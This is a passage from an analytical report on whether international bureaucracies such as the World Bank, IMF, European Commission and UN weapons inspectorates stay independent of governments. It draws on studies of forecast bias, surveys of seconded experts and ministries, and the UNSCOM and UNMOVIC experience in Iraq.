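Machen and colleagues had recommended ways to repair Doing Business, such as written procedures, outside audits, and not sharing the rankings outside the team until the report was final. They also suggested giving outside researchers the underlying data. The Bank instead promised "a new approach", as quoted in the Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*.

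The first edition of the replacement, Business Ready, came out in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. The Bank publishes the detailed data and its rules for collecting and scoring them, so outsiders can recalculate the results. It surveys companies as well as specialists. It scores each subject separately and gives no overall ranking, so a government no longer has one headline number to lobby about.

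These safeguards would have made the changes of 2017 harder to make, particularly the plan to add another territory's data. They would help less with a disputed legal judgement, because anyone can recalculate a score from the answer in the database but cannot tell from the calculation why the staff chose that answer over another defensible one. To make those choices open to checking, the Bank would need to record every late change and the reason for it, and let somebody outside the chain of command inspect the record.

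### Political bias in IMF forecasts

The investigators had emails and witnesses for two editions of one report. To find out whether international staff favour some governments more generally, researchers have to look for patterns in many results. IMF forecasts are suitable because anyone can later compare them with what happened. IMF staff start with a statistical model, then adjust its results using their own judgement and information from governments.

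*The political economy of IMF forecasts* (Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland, 2008) compared the IMF's autumn forecasts of the next year's growth and inflation with the actual figures for up to 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. It tested whether the errors were related to a country's politics, its debts to the IMF and its exchange rate. It measured a country's political closeness to the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, by the share of UN General Assembly votes in which the two countries agreed.

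On average, the IMF's inflation forecasts for rich countries were 0.24 percentage points too low, which made those countries' prospects look better than they were. Its growth forecasts for other countries were also too low, by 0.36 points, but this made their prospects look worse.

The political pattern appeared before elections. In the study's more conservative model, an election in the coming year changed the error in the inflation forecast by

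5.77 − 11.06 × V percentage points,

where V is the share of votes in agreement with the United States. For a country that agreed with it 20% of the time, the forecast was about 3.6 points too high, which is bad publicity for a government seeking re-election. The effect disappears at a share of 52% and turns into a benefit above it.

Dreher and colleagues conclude that being a friend of the United States at election time helps a country, but their figures better support the claim that not being one hurts it. France and Poland agreed with the United States in 54% of votes, which by this formula would have earned them only about 0.2 points. Dreher and colleagues estimate a larger benefit for France, 1.8 points in 2001, but most of that comes from a general effect of voting with the United States that was not statistically significant in this model.

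Other results also depended on the method. The conservative model showed lower inflation forecasts for countries that owed the IMF more, but the simpler model did not. Countries that voted with the United States received more optimistic growth forecasts, but the simpler model gave the opposite result when the researchers left out countries with high credit risk.

The study can't establish why the errors occurred. Countries with fixed exchange rates also received inflation forecasts that were too low, and Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that the staff may have wanted to avoid setting off a crisis or may have trusted fixed rates too much. Some of the bias may have started in national finance ministries, because richer and larger countries send the IMF their own full sets of projections. IMF insiders told the researchers that staff do adjust forecasts, but the statistics can't show whether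 a particular adjustment was political.

Dreher and colleagues were cautious about reform. They thought powerful countries might pay for international institutions partly because they can influence them, so the alternative to a somewhat biased IMF might be no IMF. This argument is weaker for a scientific report, because a report costs far less than a lending fund and its authors can look for other donors.

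### Officials on loan to the European Commission

If permanent international staff sometimes yield to governments, one might expect seconded officials to do so more, as Hammarskjöld feared. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a large group of seconded national experts on whom this can be tested. They stay for up to six years, their home employers keep paying their salaries, and most people assume they will go back.

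Early in 2011, researchers sent an online survey to all 1,098 of these experts, and about 400 took part. *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) summarises the results. The researchers asked the experts how far they felt they represented the Commission in their daily work, and how far they felt they represented their own government. They also asked how much weight the experts gave to the interests of each when putting forward a proposal. On both measures, the experts were more attached to the Commission than to their government.

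The researchers found only weak evidence that people who expect to return home are less independent. How the Commission treated them mattered more. Experts who felt treated like permanent staff behaved more like permanent staff.

This is encouraging, but it relies on what people say about themselves. An official who was helping a ministry at home would be unlikely to admit it in a survey, and might not be aware of favouring it. Nearly two-thirds of the experts did not take part, and they may have had different loyalties. EU governments also share laws, courts and a long habit of cooperation, so the results may not apply to officials from rival powers writing about a technology with military uses.

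*Representative bureaucracy*, a companion study by Murdoch, Trondal and Geys, found that experts from countries that wanted stronger national powers were more likely to see themselves as representatives of their home government. An international body would therefore have most reason to worry about experts seconded by the governments that trust it least.

### What ministries look for in international advice

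Governments may still listen to international staff who are biased. Several studies used surveys of officials in national ministries to examine what makes governments take international advice seriously.

*Why national ministries consider the policy advice of international bureaucracies* (Herold, Liese and colleagues, 2021) draws on answers from specialised policy units in more than a hundred countries. Ministries paid attention to an international organisation's advice mainly because they thought its staff had specialised and reliable knowledge. Outside pressure also mattered, but its effect depended partly on the organisation's reputation for expertise.

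In *The heart of bureaucratic power* (2021), Liese and colleagues asked officials in 121 countries how far they recognised nine international bureaucracies as authorities on farming and finance. The most important factor tested was whether officials thought an organisation dealt effectively with global problems. Perceived objectivity mattered least, and officials did not need to see an organisation as impartial to accept it as an authority. In *Policy recommendations of international bureaucracies* (2021), Busch, Feil and colleagues found that financial advice had more influence when staff adapted it to the country and had close links there.

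These findings seem to conflict with the claim by Cash and colleagues that advice needs legitimacy as well as credibility. But the surveys measured opinions, not decisions, and an official who likes an organisation may rate it highly on everything. The surveys also asked about routine advice on farming and finance. A ministry that believes the United States has too much influence at the IMF can still use the IMF's tax advice, because it can judge whether the advice is useful at home. It would have more trouble using a finding about a rival country's AI systems, because its staff may be unable to check it.

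Despite these results, international staff still can't be careless about political pressure. Herold and colleagues count reliability as part of expertise, and a ministry that learned about the changes to China's data would have reason to doubt the reliability of the Bank's knowledge, whatever it thought of the Bank's impartiality.

Ministries differ in how impartial they think the IMF and the World Bank are. In *Birds of a feather?* (2020), Heinzel and colleagues surveyed senior officials in more than 100 countries and found that those who shared the institutions' economic outlook were more likely to see them as impartial. They suggest that the institutions recruit people with a wider range of ideas.

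### The two weapons inspectorates for Iraq

None of these studies compares national and international staff on the same task. But the UN switched from national to international staff when it replaced its weapons inspectorate in Iraq.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and remove Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent most of the inspectors and paid their salaries. UNSCOM borrowed staff partly because most people who know how to recognise a weapons programme have worked in one. It also relied on governments for intelligence, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane.

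The inspectors supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons and uncovered much of a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied having. They left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never went back. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to gather intelligence for its own purposes. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied that he had allowed this.

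In December 1999 the Security Council replaced the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Its inspectors were UN employees, and its funding came from Iraqi oil sales that the UN controlled. UNMOVIC still accepted intelligence from governments, but Blix insisted that it would not give them intelligence in return.

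UNMOVIC worked in Iraq from November 2002 until just before the American-led invasion in March 2003. It carried out about 700 inspections and found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons apart from a few old munitions. Blix did not declare Iraq free of such weapons, because Iraq had not accounted for all the weapons it once had. The United States and Britain argued that Iraq was hiding weapons and went to war. The American-led search that followed found no large stocks either.

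UNMOVIC avoided the accusation that had ruined UNSCOM's reputation, and the change of staff and the one-way rule on intelligence probably both helped. Its findings have also held up well. But this doesn't prove that UN employees were better inspectors. UNSCOM had already done much of the work of finding and destroying weapons, while Iraq was actively concealing a programme. UNMOVIC arrived when American troops were gathering nearby, which gave Iraq a strong reason to let inspectors in. It also used UNSCOM's files and hired some of its former inspectors, so it benefited from the expertise that governments had lent to UNSCOM.
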